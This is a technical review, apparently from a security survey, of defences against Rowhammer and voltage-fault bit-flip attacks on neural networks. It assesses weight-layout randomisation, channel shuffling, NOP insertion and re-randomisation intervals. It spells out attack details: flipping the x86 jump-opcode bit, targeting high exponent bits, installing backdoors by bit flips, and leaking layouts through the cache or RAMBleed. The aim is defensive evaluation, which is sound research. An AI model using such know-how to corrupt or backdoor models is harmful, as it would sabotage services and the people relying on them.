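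The tiny network also stored both layers in one block of memory. Many programs instead request a separate block for each tensor (an array of weights), and large blocks usually start at a fixed position relative to a page. A dummy neuron in layer 1 then doesn't shift the start of layer 2. In the example, e would move by only one byte, for its own dummy column, instead of three. An identity layer in its own block would not move the weights within any other tensor, but the extra memory request may change which physical pages later tensors receive. How much ObfusBFA hides therefore depends on both the pattern and the program that loads the model.

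Shifting the layout by whole weights also preserves each bit's position within its number. A flippable memory cell that held the highest bit of one weight will hold the highest bit of another after the shift. An attacker can therefore target only these cells, so that a flip that misses the intended weight still hits the most damaging bit of another.

This makes the earlier odds too favourable to the defender. If 0.01% of all bits are vulnerable, and all of them are highest bits, they make up 0.08% of the highest bits. The chance that at least one of 20 flips hits a vulnerable bit then rises from 0.2% to 1.6%. If instead the highest bit of 1% of the weights is vulnerable, as in the larger estimate, the chance rises from 2.5% back to 18%.

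Moving whole weights suits quantised models but gives floating-point models hardly any protection from untargeted attacks. Flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight can be enough to break a floating-point model, and moving the weight leaves that bit in the same place within the number.

### Reordering channels

*HammerDodger* (Gongye, Luo and colleagues, 2023) proposed hiding weights by reordering a network's channels. A channel in an image classifier is the counterpart of a neuron. It is a set of small filters that together produce one map of a feature, such as edges. If the defence reorders one layer's output channels, it must reorder the next layer's input channels in the same way.

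The algorithm draws a random order s for each hidden layer. It copies output channel s(1) of that layer to the first place, s(2) to the second, and so on. It then copies the input channels of the next layer in the same order. The four batch-normalisation values of each channel move with it. Layers without weights, such as activations and pooling, need no change. A special loader reads the weights from disk in the shuffled order, so the original layout never appears in memory.

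The input channels of the first layer keep their order because they are the colours of the picture, and so do the outputs of the last layer because they are the network's answers. Residual networks such as ResNet add the output of one layer to the output of a later one, channel by channel, so both layers must use the same order.

The number of possible channel orders overstates the protection, because the attacker does not need the whole order. A layer with n channels has n! orders, about 2 · 10¹³ for 16 channels and 10⁸⁹ for 64, but a weight in a hidden layer with 16 input and 16 output channels can end up in only 16 · 16 = 256 places, which amounts to 8 bits of secrecy. In the first layer, where only the output channels move, a weight has 16 possible places. Wider layers give more protection, with 262,144 places for 512 channels on each side. If several layers share an order, an attacker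 who learns it for one knows it for the others.

Channel shuffling does not reorder the model's outputs, which matters for targeted attacks. Each weight in the last layer belongs to one answer, and shuffling moves it only among that answer's weights. An attacker who wants a classifier to output "goose" more or less often still knows which bytes belong to "goose", but no longer knows which feature each byte weighs. Gongye and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so their results do not show how much this knowledge helps an attacker.

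Gongye and colleagues based their argument on an 8-bit ResNet-20 that correctly classified 92.6% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object. Ten bit flips chosen by the progressive bit search reduced it to random guessing, while random flips barely lowered its accuracy. For the main tests, they computed 20 sets of damaging flips per network and applied them to 4,000 shuffled copies. Average accuracy stayed high, but the best and worst copies differed widely because some flips happened to land on vulnerable bits.

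They therefore added a monitor that stores 20 images and the raw scores the undamaged model gives them. After each batch of ordinary work, it runs the model on one of these images and compares the new scores with the stored ones. If the average difference exceeds a threshold, the program reloads the model from disk. With a strict threshold, three ResNets lost little or no accuracy. The monitor is suited to detecting a collapse in overall accuracy, but it could miss a backdoor that doesn't affect ordinary images, since none of the 20 images contains the trigger.

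The argument for HammerDodger also rests on the assumption that attackers can make only about a dozen flips, since more than one reliable flip per page was hard to get. ROBBIN has since weakened that assumption by making about five flips per page on the same small network. Gongye and colleagues dropped the one-per-page limit in their tests, but an attacker with many more flips gets more hits by chance on every layout.

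### Hiding the order from an attacker who is still learning

Channel shuffling can also keep an attacker from finding the vulnerable weights. *DeepShuffle* (Luo, Rakin and colleagues, 2024) uses it on FPGAs, reconfigurable chips that several cloud customers may share. It defends against Deep-Dup, an attack that relies on voltage drops rather than Rowhammer. A malicious customer on the same chip suddenly draws a lot of power, which lowers the voltage and makes the chip receive wrong values while it is loading the victim's weights from external memory.

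The Deep-Dup attacker does not know the weights and so uses an evolutionary search to decide when to attack. The search tries different moments, keeps those that raise the loss most, and varies them further. It works because each weight is transmitted at the same moment in every run of the model. DeepShuffle changes the order of transmission for every run, so an attack at a moment that did great damage in one run may hit an unimportant weight in the next.

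The results varied widely between networks. An attack round here is one further fault added to the attack, and Luo and colleagues stopped at 1,000 rounds:

| Network | Accuracy before attack | After attack, undefended | After attack, with DeepShuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 (CIFAR-10) | 90.13% | 11.98% (241 rounds) | 72.8% (1,000 rounds) |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 90.79% | 11.8% (68 rounds) | 11.8% (456 rounds) |
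| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 69.5% | 0.22% (213 rounds) | 6.84% (1,000 rounds) |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 75.78% | 0.52% (374 rounds) | 60.7% (1,000 rounds) |
| MobileNet-V2 (ImageNet) | 71.13% | 0.13% (2 rounds) | 1.88% (20 rounds) |

The defence protected VGG-11 and ResNet-50 but only delayed the collapse of the other three models. Luo and colleagues count ResNet-18 as a success because 1,000 rounds of attack did not reduce its accuracy to the level reached without the defence. Its accuracy still fell below 7%, which makes it useless to its owner.

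The defence did better against a targeted attack that tried to make the model misjudge ships. On VGG-11 without the defence, 434 rounds of the attack cut the share of correctly recognised ships to 1.8%. With the defence, the share was still 95% after 1,000 rounds. On ResNet-20, the share was 69.75% with the defence, compared with 1.88% after 188 rounds without it.

Luo and colleagues also gave the attacker knowledge of the defence and let the search compare more candidates per round. Increasing the candidates from 5 to 500 reduced the rounds needed to ruin the shuffled ResNet-20 from 456 to 106, but increased the runs of the model from 1.2 million to 27 million. Without the defence, 174,000 runs had been enough. Shuffling therefore did not prevent the attack, but of the successful attacks, even the one with the fewest runs needed about seven times as many as before. The protection also fell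 quickly when the order changed less often. With 20 candidates, the attacker needed 193 rounds if the order changed at every run, 73 if it changed at every fifth run, and 16 without the defence.

None of this applies directly to Rowhammer. DeepShuffle mainly disrupts the search for the weights that matter, but a Rowhammer attacker with a copy of the model can do that search beforehand on their own machine. The attacker then needs only the weights' current positions in memory.

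### Rotating bits and scattering groups

Shuffling and padding hide which weight a flip hits, but not which bit within that weight. RREC, a 2022 defence by Liu and colleagues, instead hides the bit's position by rotating the order of the bits within a weight, so that the highest bit may be stored at any of eight places in the byte. According to Gongye and colleagues, it requires the owner to retrain the model, which rules it out for many users of ready-made models.

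If the eight rotations are equally likely, a flip at a chosen place in a chosen weight hits the highest bit with probability 1/8. This gives little protection against an attacker who needs only one hit and can try several weights, because eight independent attempts have a 66% chance of at least one hit. An attack that must hit the highest bit in each of 13 weights at once succeeds with probability 8⁻¹³, or about 2 in 10¹². As with shifts, this holds only if each weight has its own rotation.

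Combining the two methods, so that the layout both moves weights and rotates their bits, would fix the weakness of whole-weight shifts, because a misplaced flip would then hit a low bit as often as a high one.

*SANAI* protects weights with an error-correcting code that can repair up to four flipped bits in each group of weights. If neighbouring weights formed a group, an attacker could defeat the code by concentrating five flips in one place. SANAI therefore assigns weights to groups using a permutation that depends on a secret key. Five flips in one place then almost always fall into five different groups, and the code repairs them all.

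For a model with 1,000 groups, the paper estimates that an attacker without the key needs around 400 flips before any group fails. This estimate is cautious, since by a direct calculation 400 flips have only about a 6% chance of overloading at least one group, and an even chance takes around 680. The secret layout gives more protection here than in ObfusBFA or HammerDodger because the scattered flips are repaired instead of staying in the model. However, an attacker who flips bits at GPUThor's rates could still eventually exceed this margin.

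### The ObfusBFA results

In the main weight experiment, Yan and colleagues chose damaging bits in the original model, as an attacker with a public copy would, and applied the flips to models with and without the defence. On ResNet-50, the untargeted attack reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0.10%, no better than random guessing. With the defence, accuracy was 75.85%, about the same as an undamaged ResNet-50. They report similar protection for other image classifiers and datasets.

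This is strong evidence that an attacker who ignores the defence fails, as the re-check in Algorithm 1 would lead one to expect. The result mainly confirms that accidental flips in live weights were harmless, in an architecture that had already tolerated random flips well.

The same experiments covered three targeted attacks. T-BFA makes a model confuse particular classes. In its original demonstration, flipping 27 of the 88 million weight bits in a ResNet-18 made it classify every hen as a goose. TBT installs a backdoor. TA-LBF makes the model misclassify one chosen image while trying to leave its other predictions unchanged. The defence considerably lowered the success rates of all three. Targeted attacks are easier for a randomised layout to defend against because they need several bit flips to work together towards a particular result, and random faults will hardly ever produce that combination.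 A model can still lose accuracy when a targeted attack fails, so accuracy after the attack is the more important measure.

The most important test is against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) describes a backdoor attack that flipped 95 bits of a ResNet-32 and succeeded on 91.46% of triggered images. Weight reconstruction, a defence that spreads the effect of a flip over other weights, cut this to 32.89% when the attacker computed the flips without knowing about it. When the attacker computed them on the defended model, the attack succeeded 94.04% of the time. This was possible because weight reconstruction has no secret, so the attacker could work on an exact copy of the defended model. An attacker can't do this with ObfusBFA, but may still be able to do better than using the old addresses.

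Yan and colleagues let their adaptive attacker flip a window of x positions around each expected position, with x between 3 and 11, and the defence held. However, even if each position is a whole byte, a window of 11 reaches only five bytes to either side, while one dummy channel in a typical layer with 3 × 3 filters and 64 input channels moves the following channels by 3 · 3 · 64 = 576 bytes. The window would almost never contain the targeted weight, so the test amounts to trying up to 11 times as many misplaced flips.

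An attacker who knows the method would look further away, but at far fewer places. Consider a fully connected layer, stored row by row with m weights per row. Counting from zero, the weight in row r and column c starts at position r·m + c. Suppose the defender inserts d dummy rows above it and k dummy columns, of which j are to its left. The weight is then at position

(r + d)(m + k) + c + j.

If the layer starts at a known address and the defender never inserts more than ten dummy rows and ten dummy columns, this formula gives at most 11 · 66 = 726 positions, however large the layer is. Some positions will be more likely than others, because different draws can give the same position.

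Eleven guesses at 726 equally likely positions would succeed in 1.5% of cases, so the defence might well work against this attacker too, at least where an attack needs many hits at once. But only a test in which the attacker flips bits at the most likely positions could show that. If the layers form one continuous block, the shifts from earlier layers add to the uncertainty. A test should therefore also vary how the program stores its tensors.

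The comparison with other defences is even weaker, because Yan and colleagues took the figures for those defences from their original papers. For DeepShuffle they quote a 571% increase in attack effort, which is the rise from 68 to 456 rounds on ResNet-20. That figure is for voltage faults and an attacker who does not know the weights, so it cannot be compared with a result for an attacker who knows the model and flips stored bits. A fair comparison would test each defence on the same network, against the same flips and an attacker with the same knowledge.

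The experiments on weights also include no language models. Zero neurons should work inside the feed-forward layers of a transformer, the architecture behind these models, since GELU and similar functions map zero to zero. Adding zeros to the values that pass from block to block needs more care, because transformers repeatedly normalise these values by an average over all of them, and an extra zero changes that average. The defender would have to correct the scale or leave those dimensions unchanged. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), a later defence that rotates activations instead of weight bits, was tested on language models, but those tests did not cover randomised positions.

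*ObfusBFA* is a preprint from June 2025, and there appears to be neither a peer-reviewed version nor an independent replication of its weight experiments.

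## Randomising the layout of compiled code

ObfusBFA also randomises the machine code that runs the model. Here Yan and colleagues use dummy instructions instead of dummy neurons.

### How one bit reverses a jump

A processor executes instructions in the order they are stored in memory until it reaches a jump. A conditional jump sends the processor to another address if a test succeeds, such as whether the last two numbers compared were equal. Otherwise, the processor continues with the next instruction. Compilers use these jumps to implement loops and if-statements.

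On x86 processors, which most PCs and servers use, the code for "jump if equal" is 0x74 and the code for "jump if not equal" is 0x75. In binary they are 01110100 and 01110101, so flipping the last bit reverses the condition. The other conditional jumps come in similar pairs, such as "jump if greater" and "jump if less or equal". The altered instruction is still valid and has the same length, so the program often keeps running but takes the wrong branch. For example, a loop that should add up all the products in a row of a matrix may stop after the first one.

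Code is also an attractive target because programs share it. Most Linux programs load a library such as OpenBLAS from a separate file, and the operating system keeps one copy of that file in memory for all of them. A single bit flip in this copy affects every model that uses the library. The operating system doesn't detect the change and keeps supplying the damaged copy.

### FrameFlip and the attack on compiled models

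FrameFlip was the first attack to exploit this. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) reversed branches in OpenBLAS's matrix multiplication routine one at a time and measured the effect on ten combinations of network and dataset. They then used Rowhammer to flip a single bit in a computer's DDR4 memory. Accuracy fell to chance or below in every case, and three ImageNet classifiers dropped from 72–76% to zero. A model can do worse than guessing because the reversed branch causes the same error for every input.

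The attacker did not need to know the model, because mostly the same branches were harmful in all ten cases. However, FrameFlip only works on models that run on the CPU and load the library dynamically. Li and colleagues did not test graphics cards, but GPUBreach has since used a different method to alter a branch in Nvidia's cuBLAS library there.

Some models do not use a shared library, because deep-learning compilers such as TVM and Glow turn each model into its own program, with matrix routines tailored to it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, examined 16 of these executables. They called a code bit vulnerable if flipping it alone reduced a classifier to chance accuracy, or badly distorted an image generator's output, without crashing the program. Between 0.52% and 7.54% of the code bits were vulnerable. Quantised models had the lowest shares, but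 each still had more than 11,000 vulnerable bits.

Many of these bits were vulnerable in every executable with the same architecture, whatever its weights. An attacker who knew only the architecture could therefore choose bits that worked about 70% of the time, compared with about 2% for bits chosen at random. On real DDR4 memory, Chen and colleagues needed 1.4 bit flips on average.

### Searching for vulnerable jumps

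ObfusBFA's search covers only conditional jumps, as FrameFlip's did. It reverses one jump, writes out the altered library, runs the model on test images and records the jump's address if accuracy falls. Then it restores the jump and moves on to the next. It doesn't record jumps whose reversal crashes the program.

Yan and colleagues tested the 154,554 jumps in OpenBLAS this way. Of these, 85 (0.055%) lowered accuracy and 148 (0.096%) caused crashes or timeouts. The researchers conclude that code tolerates random flips as well as weights do.

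OpenBLAS contains many routines that an image classifier never calls, and reversing a jump in unused code does no harm. The functions with vulnerable jumps come from only eight source files. In the matrix routine that Li and colleagues examined, reversing any one of 12 of the 116 branches reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet to zero. A flip that misses its target by a few dozen bytes will often land in the same heavily used routine, so the share of vulnerable bits in that routine matters more than the average for the library.

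The list of vulnerable jumps also depends on which program calls the library. With the same compiler setting, the search found 85 when a C++ program ran ResNet-50 and 29 when PyTorch did.

A more serious gap is that the search ignores all other instructions. In *BITSHIELD*, which presents a defence based on integrity checks, Chen, Yuan and colleagues tested every code bit of a ResNet-50 that TVM had compiled for ImageNet. They found 22,008 vulnerable bits, or 4.8% of the code, and across their executables such bits were spread throughout the code. In one example, a flip replaced an instruction that copies a value with one that ends the function early. Yan and colleagues found 72 vulnerable jumps in their own TVM build of the same network. Their later version of TVM is unlikely to explain a factor of about 300, especially as they counted any loss of accuracy, while the full scan counted only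 a collapse to chance.

### Inserting instructions that do nothing

The dummy instruction is the NOP ("no operation"), which takes up one byte on x86 and only makes the processor move on to the next instruction. ObfusBFA inserts a random number of NOPs before each vulnerable jump and, with a lower probability, before other instructions.

Suppose a function begins with a three-byte comparison, followed by a vulnerable jump at byte 3. If the defender inserts four NOPs between the two, the jump moves to byte 7, and a flip aimed at byte 3 hits a NOP. The NOPs don't change the comparison's result, so the jump still works as before.

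A bit flip in a NOP can do more harm than one in a weight of a zero neuron, though. Each of the eight single-bit flips turns a NOP (0x90) into another instruction. Flipping the last bit, for example, gives 0x91, which swaps the contents of two registers (the processor's small working stores). Whether the swap matters depends on what the surrounding code does with those registers.

A compiler translates source code into an intermediate form, optimises it and then produces machine instructions. The optimiser could move or delete NOPs added to the source code, and in the intermediate form it is hard to tell where a given instruction will end up in the finished file. Yan and colleagues therefore modified LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, to insert the NOPs after all optimisations, just before it writes out the machine code. A separate file lists where the NOPs go and how many go in each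 place.

Inserting NOPs into a finished library would break it, because a jump stores the distance to its destination and that distance may have changed. LLVM avoids this by calculating the distances after the NOPs are inserted. If a destination is too far away for the two-byte form of a jump, LLVM uses a six-byte form instead, which shifts the following code by another four bytes.

To use the altered OpenBLAS, the defender sets LD_PRELOAD, a Linux setting that names a library to be searched before all others. The program's calls then go to the altered copy without any change to the program itself. A TVM executable has no separate library to replace, so Yan and colleagues export the code from TVM in LLVM's own format and compile it with the modified LLVM.

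### How alignment absorbs a shift

Not every NOP moves the code that follows. Suppose function A starts at byte 0 and is 100 bytes long, and function B comes next. If functions have to start at multiples of 16, the compiler places B at byte 112 and fills the 12 bytes in between with padding. The first 12 NOPs in A only use up this padding, and B stays where it was. With n NOPs in A, B starts at

16 · ⌈(100 + n)/16⌉,

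where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If the defender draws n from 0 to 63 with equal probability, the result is:

| NOPs in A | Start of B | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 112 | 20% |
| 13–28 | 128 | 25% |
| 29–44 | 144 | 25% |
| 45–60 | 160 | 25% |
| 61–63 | 176 | 5% |

The 64 possible draws give only five positions. If the defender draws from 0 to 15 instead, B doesn't move in 81% of cases.

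In one OpenBLAS build, adding 37,085 NOPs enlarged the file by 27 KB, about a quarter less than expected at one byte per NOP. The padding between functions may have absorbed some of the NOPs, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A single extra NOP can also push the next function 16 bytes further, and over many functions the two effects should roughly cancel out.

NOPs inside B still move the instructions after them byte by byte. Each jump on ObfusBFA's list has NOPs directly in front of it, so it can shift by single bytes. Vulnerable instructions that the search missed may be in functions without NOPs, which move only in steps of 16 bytes. Compilers often align the starts of loops as well, which can absorb shifts within a function.

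The attacker needs only one correct guess among 85 jumps. With one guess at each jump, the chance of at least one correct guess is 99.6% if each jump has 16 equally likely positions, and 2% if each has 4,096. The fine shift is not enough by itself, so the defence also needs the larger shifts that build up over earlier functions. These shifts move a jump near the start of the altered code only a little. In practice, wrong guesses could also crash the program before the attacker finds the right position.

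### The results for OpenBLAS and TVM

Yan and colleagues tested three networks, including a VGG-16 trained on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. They ran OpenBLAS under a C++ program and under PyTorch, and tested TVM executables separately. The OpenBLAS figures below are for the compiler setting O2; O1 and O3 gave similar results. The undefended accuracy is an average over the vulnerable jumps.

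| Software | Network | Vulnerable jumps | Accuracy before attack | After attack, undefended | After attack, with ObfusBFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBLAS, C++ | ResNet-20 | 85 | 97.00% | 36.50% | 97.00% |
| OpenBLAS, C++ | VGG-16 | 64 | 98.24% | 22.50% | 98.24% |
| OpenBLAS, C++ | ResNet-50 | 85 | 91.67% | 31.20% | 91.67% |
| OpenBLAS, PyTorch | ResNet-20 | 34 | 81.25% | 25.14% | 81.25% |
| OpenBLAS, PyTorch | VGG-16 | 34 | 95.31% | 11.81% | 95.31% |
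| OpenBLAS, PyTorch | ResNet-50 | 29 | 87.50% | 6.25% | 87.50% |
| TVM | ResNet-20 | 94 | 80.50% | 17.98% | 80.50% |
| TVM | VGG-16 | 112 | 98.50% | 16.83% | 98.50% |
| TVM | ResNet-50 | 72 | 85.00% | 21.25% | 85.00% |

With the defence, accuracy was exactly the same as before the attack in every row. In a later version of the paper, Yan and colleagues report the same for OpenBLAS built directly into the program and for FBGEMM, another matrix library. (That version also adds weight experiments on three language models, which the 2025 version lacked.)

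### Simulated flips and small samples

For the FrameFlip tests, Yan and colleagues reversed the jumps in LLVM's intermediate form, and they report no test with a real Rowhammer attack. This favours the attacker in one way, because every flip succeeds, whereas a real attacker needs a suitable flippable cell. But it leaves out the unintended flips that often accompany an intended one. A fair test of the defended library must alter the compiled file at the jump's old address, because a change in the intermediate form follows the jump wherever the compiler puts it. Yan and colleagues don't describe how they did this.

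The samples were also small. Yan and colleagues say they used only a subset of the test images because experiments on processors take a long time, but they don't give its size. All three PyTorch accuracies in the table match whole numbers of correct answers out of 64 (52, 61 and 56), and the TVM accuracies would fit 200 images. ResNet-50's accuracies of 85% to 92% on ImageNet are well above the 76% that Li and colleagues measured for the same network and the 75.84% in ObfusBFA's own weight experiments. The undamaged accuracy of VGG-16 under C++ is 98.24% in the 2025 version and 95.31% in the later one, although the accuracies under attack are unchanged.

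Testing on 64 images is enough to detect a large effect, such as the fall from 87.5% to 6.25%, but small losses are hard to rule out. A fault that changes the answer for one image in a hundred would leave all 64 answers unchanged about half the time. The search for vulnerable jumps relies on the same kind of measurement, so it may have missed jumps where a fault does only slight damage.

The perfect TVM result for ResNet-50 is also hard to reconcile with the full scan by Chen and colleagues, which found 4.8% of code bits vulnerable. If the 72 displaced flips had hit random code bits, three or four should have reduced the model to chance accuracy, and the probability that none did is about 3%. The different TVM versions may explain the discrepancy. Another possible reason is that the displaced flips were not random, because a shift by whole bytes always leaves them on the lowest bit of a byte.

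### The adaptive test

Yan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows that the defence inserts NOPs and that functions move in steps of 16 bytes. For each vulnerable address a, this attacker flips all bits in the range

a − x₁ + 16·x₂ to a + x₁ + 16·x₂,

where x₁ runs from 5 to 45 in steps of five and x₂ is 0, 1 or 2. Accuracy didn't fall in any of the tests, but crashes and timeouts became more frequent. They give no figures for the increase.

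The ranges reach at most 45 bytes back and 77 bytes forward. The defence added between about 5,000 and 64,000 NOPs to OpenBLAS, which must have moved many jumps much further. The test therefore has the same weakness as the test on weights.

The result also depends on whether the attacker flips the bits in a range together or one at a time, which is unclear from the description. Flipping them all together would corrupt dozens of neighbouring instructions. The program would then probably crash if it used that code, even if the range contained the vulnerable jump, and would be unaffected if it didn't. Such a test could hardly ever produce the outcome the attacker wants, a program that runs normally but with low accuracy. A more informative test would flip one bit at a time at the most likely positions and count wrong answers and crashes separately.

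The crashes are harmful in themselves. ObfusBFA leaves bits that only cause crashes off its list because a crash exposes the attack, but a crash would be enough for an attacker who only wants to take a service offline.

### The older practice of software diversity

Compilers could insert random NOPs for security long before anyone attacked neural networks through their code. Homescu and colleagues described a version in 2013, and Larsen and colleagues surveyed the wider field of automated software diversity in 2014. Like ASLR, these methods aimed to stop code-reuse attacks, which depend on knowing the addresses of code already in memory. They give each copy of a program a different layout, so an attack prepared on one copy fails on another.

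Yan and colleagues argue that software diversity is not enough against bit flips. Some of its methods, such as replacing an instruction with an equivalent one, may leave the code after it at the same offsets. Diversifying all of the code could also slow down libraries that experts have tuned for speed, and the methods take no account of which bits are vulnerable.

The point about offsets is correct, but it doesn't apply to NOP insertion, the method ObfusBFA uses. The concern about speed is plausible, but Homescu and colleagues had already dealt with it by inserting fewer NOPs in the code a program runs most often. That saves time, but it would give the least protection to the inner loops of matrix multiplication, where a reversed jump can do the most damage. ObfusBFA puts its NOPs before the jumps it has found to be vulnerable, wherever they are.

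The benefit of this selection is less clear, because Yan and colleagues did not compare ObfusBFA with plain NOP insertion at the same density, for either speed or protection. In TVM executables, a search limited to jumps finds only a small fraction of the vulnerable bits, so spreading NOPs evenly over all functions might protect them just as well.

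## Keeping the layout secret and changing it in time

Dummy neurons and NOPs protect a model only while their positions stay secret, but the layout can leak in several ways on a machine shared with the attacker. Yan and colleagues treat side channels, which reveal data through effects such as running time, as out of scope.

### How a layout leaks

The simplest way to learn the layout is to read the library file. Linux systems normally let every user read the shared libraries, because every user's programs need them. Shacham, Page and colleagues pointed out in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004) that any user can therefore look up a library's layout, even if the compiler has put its functions in random order. In ObfusBFA, either the altered OpenBLAS file or the separate list of NOPs is enough to reveal the whole layout. Ordinary file permissions can prevent this if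 the defender sets them.

Leaks through the cache are harder to prevent. A processor keeps recently used memory in its cache, in lines of 64 bytes, and an attacker on the same core can tell from their own access times which parts of the cache another program has used. In the first-level cache of most x86 processors, bits 6 to 11 of a memory address determine which part of the cache it uses. These bits belong to the page offset, which layout randomisation is meant to hide. If functions start at multiples of 16 bytes, a function has 256 possible page offsets, and an attacker who learns which line it starts in can narrow them to four.

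For weights, knowing just the sizes of the matrices can help an attacker. Cache Telepathy, a 2020 attack, used the cache to monitor a program's matrix routines and infer the dimensions of the network's layers. An attacker who already has the original model could use the same information to count dummies, since a layer that has grown from 512 to 517 neurons must contain five. The attacker still wouldn't know where the dummies are, but in the earlier example of a fully connected layer with up to ten dummy rows and ten dummy columns, knowing that there are five of each cuts the possible positions of a weight from 726 to 36.

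Yan and colleagues acknowledge that dummies could slow down a GPU enough to be detected from its running time, but they consider such an attack infeasible. One reason they give is that the attacker has no timing profile of the original model for comparison. This contradicts their threat model, in which the attacker has the original model and could therefore time it on a similar machine. They also note that other researchers have used dummy operations to hide a model's architecture from side-channel attacks. The attackers in that work were trying to identify an unknown network, which is harder than finding the changes in a known one.

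Attackers can also use Rowhammer to read memory. Whether a cell flips depends partly on the bits stored directly above and below it, so flips in the attacker's own pages reveal information about the neighbouring rows. RAMBleed, published by Kwong and colleagues in 2020, used this effect to recover a cryptographic key, and DeepSteal applied it to neural network weights in 2022.

An attacker with a copy of the original model would need to read very little memory. In principle, 24 bits can identify one position among 10 million, although real weights would take more because many have similar values. At the speed of FAULT+PROBE, which uses a different Rowhammer method to read memory, reading 24 bits would take a little over an hour.

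In 2025, GPUHammer used access times to work out which addresses on a graphics card share a memory bank. This reveals how the card arranges its memory, but not where a particular weight is stored. However, an attacker who gains full access to the card's memory, as GPUBreach did, can discover any layout.

### The record of ASLR

Attackers have had more than twenty years to work on ASLR, so its record gives some idea of how long a secret layout lasts. Shacham and colleagues attacked an Apache web server on a 32-bit Linux machine protected by PaX, which randomised 16 bits of the address of the library they needed. Each wrong guess crashed a worker process, but the server replaced it with one that had the same layout, so the attacker could keep guessing. In ten trials, the attack took from 29 to 810 seconds, with an average of 216.

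A contributor to the Dailydave mailing list objected that this speed depended on favourable conditions, particularly an Apache configuration that allowed 150 simultaneous connections. Shacham and colleagues had used 150 because it was Apache's default. The objection is fair for other programs, since the same 16 bits take much longer to find if guesses are slow. At one guess a minute, which is more realistic for Rowhammer, the average of 32,768 guesses would take about 23 days. But the 8 to 12 bits estimated earlier for a function near the end of OpenBLAS would take only between two hours and a day and a half to guess on average.

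Shacham and colleagues doubted that watching for crashes, the safeguard PaX relied on, would help much. If the watcher shuts the program down after a crash, an attacker can take the service offline at will. If it reacts only after ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute indefinitely. A wrong guess at a weight's location usually causes no crash, but the attacker can still recognise a successful guess by sending the model inputs and comparing its answers with the original model's.

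Other attackers can find the layout by reading memory instead of guessing. Under ordinary ASLR, a single leaked address in a library reveals the position of everything else in it. Fine-grained ASLR, which can also move individual instructions, is meant to prevent this. *Just-In-Time Code Reuse* (Snow, Monrose and colleagues, 2013) showed that an attacker who can read memory repeatedly can map even a fine-grained layout while the program is running. The method starts from one leaked code address, reads the page that contains it, and follows the calls and jumps in that page to further pages.

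The whole process took 22.5 seconds and needed only 50 pages with a real vulnerability in Internet Explorer 8. With a vulnerability that Snow and colleagues planted in Internet Explorer 10, it took 15.4 seconds using a slow way of reading memory and 2.3 seconds using a fast one. These times assume a software bug that exposes memory, which a Rowhammer attacker may not have. Still, once an attacker can read memory at a reasonable speed, randomising the layout more finely delays the attack by only seconds.

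Gras and colleagues showed in 2017 that hardware can leak an ASLR layout even when the software has no such bug. The processor's page-table lookups leave traces in the cache, and they used these traces to recover the addresses of a browser's code and data within minutes, from JavaScript running in a web page. The attack reveals which virtual page something is on, but not how the contents of that page have shifted, so it would not expose ObfusBFA's dummies.

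### How often the layout must change

Re-randomisation replaces the layout before the attacker can use what they have learned. It does little against guessing, as the PaX formulas showed. Shacham and colleagues calculated that it at most doubles the expected number of guesses, but they expected it to limit the damage when a layout leaks in some other way, because the leaked information goes out of date.

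Suppose that learning the layout takes a time L and that flipping the chosen bits takes a further time F. If the defender draws a new layout every T seconds, the attacker cannot finish in time as long as

T < L + F.

Both times should be the shortest the attacker can achieve, since faster attempts could succeed if averages were used. L includes only the time needed to learn what the attacker must relearn after each renewal. This excludes mapping the flippable cells, because they stay where they are. F covers all the flips that must be present at the same time, so an attack that needs 13 flips has a longer F than one that needs a single flip.

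ObfusBFA's suggested interval is ten minutes. To justify it, Yan and colleagues write in one place that flipping bits with Rowhammer can take "multiple hours", and in another that it may take "dozens of seconds". If F is several hours, the condition holds even for an attacker who learns the layout instantly, and renewing it once an hour would be enough. If F is 30 seconds, the defence is safe only if learning the layout takes more than nine and a half minutes. With a shorter L, the attacker controls the model for part of every interval:

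| Time to learn the layout (L) | Time to flip the bits (F) | Share of each ten-minute interval after the flips |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 92% |
| 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 45% |
| 9.5 minutes | 30 seconds | 0% |
| Any | 2 hours | 0% |

The two figures for F may describe different parts of the attack. Finding flippable cells can take hours or days, but flipping a cell already found takes much less time. Since the attacker can still use those cells after a renewal, the defender should plan for an F of dozens of seconds. Whether the ten-minute interval is safe then depends on L, for which Yan and colleagues give no measurement.

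They argue instead that the timing favours the defender, because an update takes less than a second and flipping bits takes dozens of seconds. But however fast the update is, the attacker has the whole interval between two updates to work in. Because updates are so fast, the defender could make that interval much shorter. In their tests, recompiling the eight relevant source files of OpenBLAS took 0.683 seconds and generating the library took another 0.103. Renewing the code every 20 seconds would satisfy the condition for an F of 30 seconds, whatever L is.

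This works only if the defender keeps the list of vulnerable jumps between renewals. Yan and colleagues suggest running the "entire pipeline" each time and say it typically finishes within a few seconds. However, the search for vulnerable jumps in OpenBLAS needs 154,554 runs of the model, which would take 43 hours at one second per run.

Earlier work on code reuse also suggests short intervals. Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP*, measured how quickly an attacker of the kind Snow and colleagues describe can collect the pieces of code they need. In the applications they tested, the longest safe interval was between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds. They also found that randomising individual instructions once defeated the current search techniques, so some fine-grained layouts are harder to exploit than others. These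 intervals do not carry over directly to bit-flip attacks, because a bit-flip attacker needs to find the position of one vulnerable jump or a few weights.

An attacker who learns the layout also can't always flip a chosen bit, because the vulnerable bit must be on a flippable cell. When a renewal loads the weights into new physical pages, the attacker must influence where those pages go before knowing what they will contain. If the pages are placed at random, the chance that at least one vulnerable bit is on a flippable cell is about one in ten, as calculated earlier for a model with 80 million bits at GPUThor's flip rate.

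Every renewal gives the attacker another chance, though. After seven renewals, or 70 minutes at ObfusBFA's interval, a vulnerable bit will more likely than not have been on a flippable cell at least once. The attacker can use that placement only until the next renewal, and an attack that needs 13 particular bits at once will almost never get a suitable one.

### Starting from a clean copy

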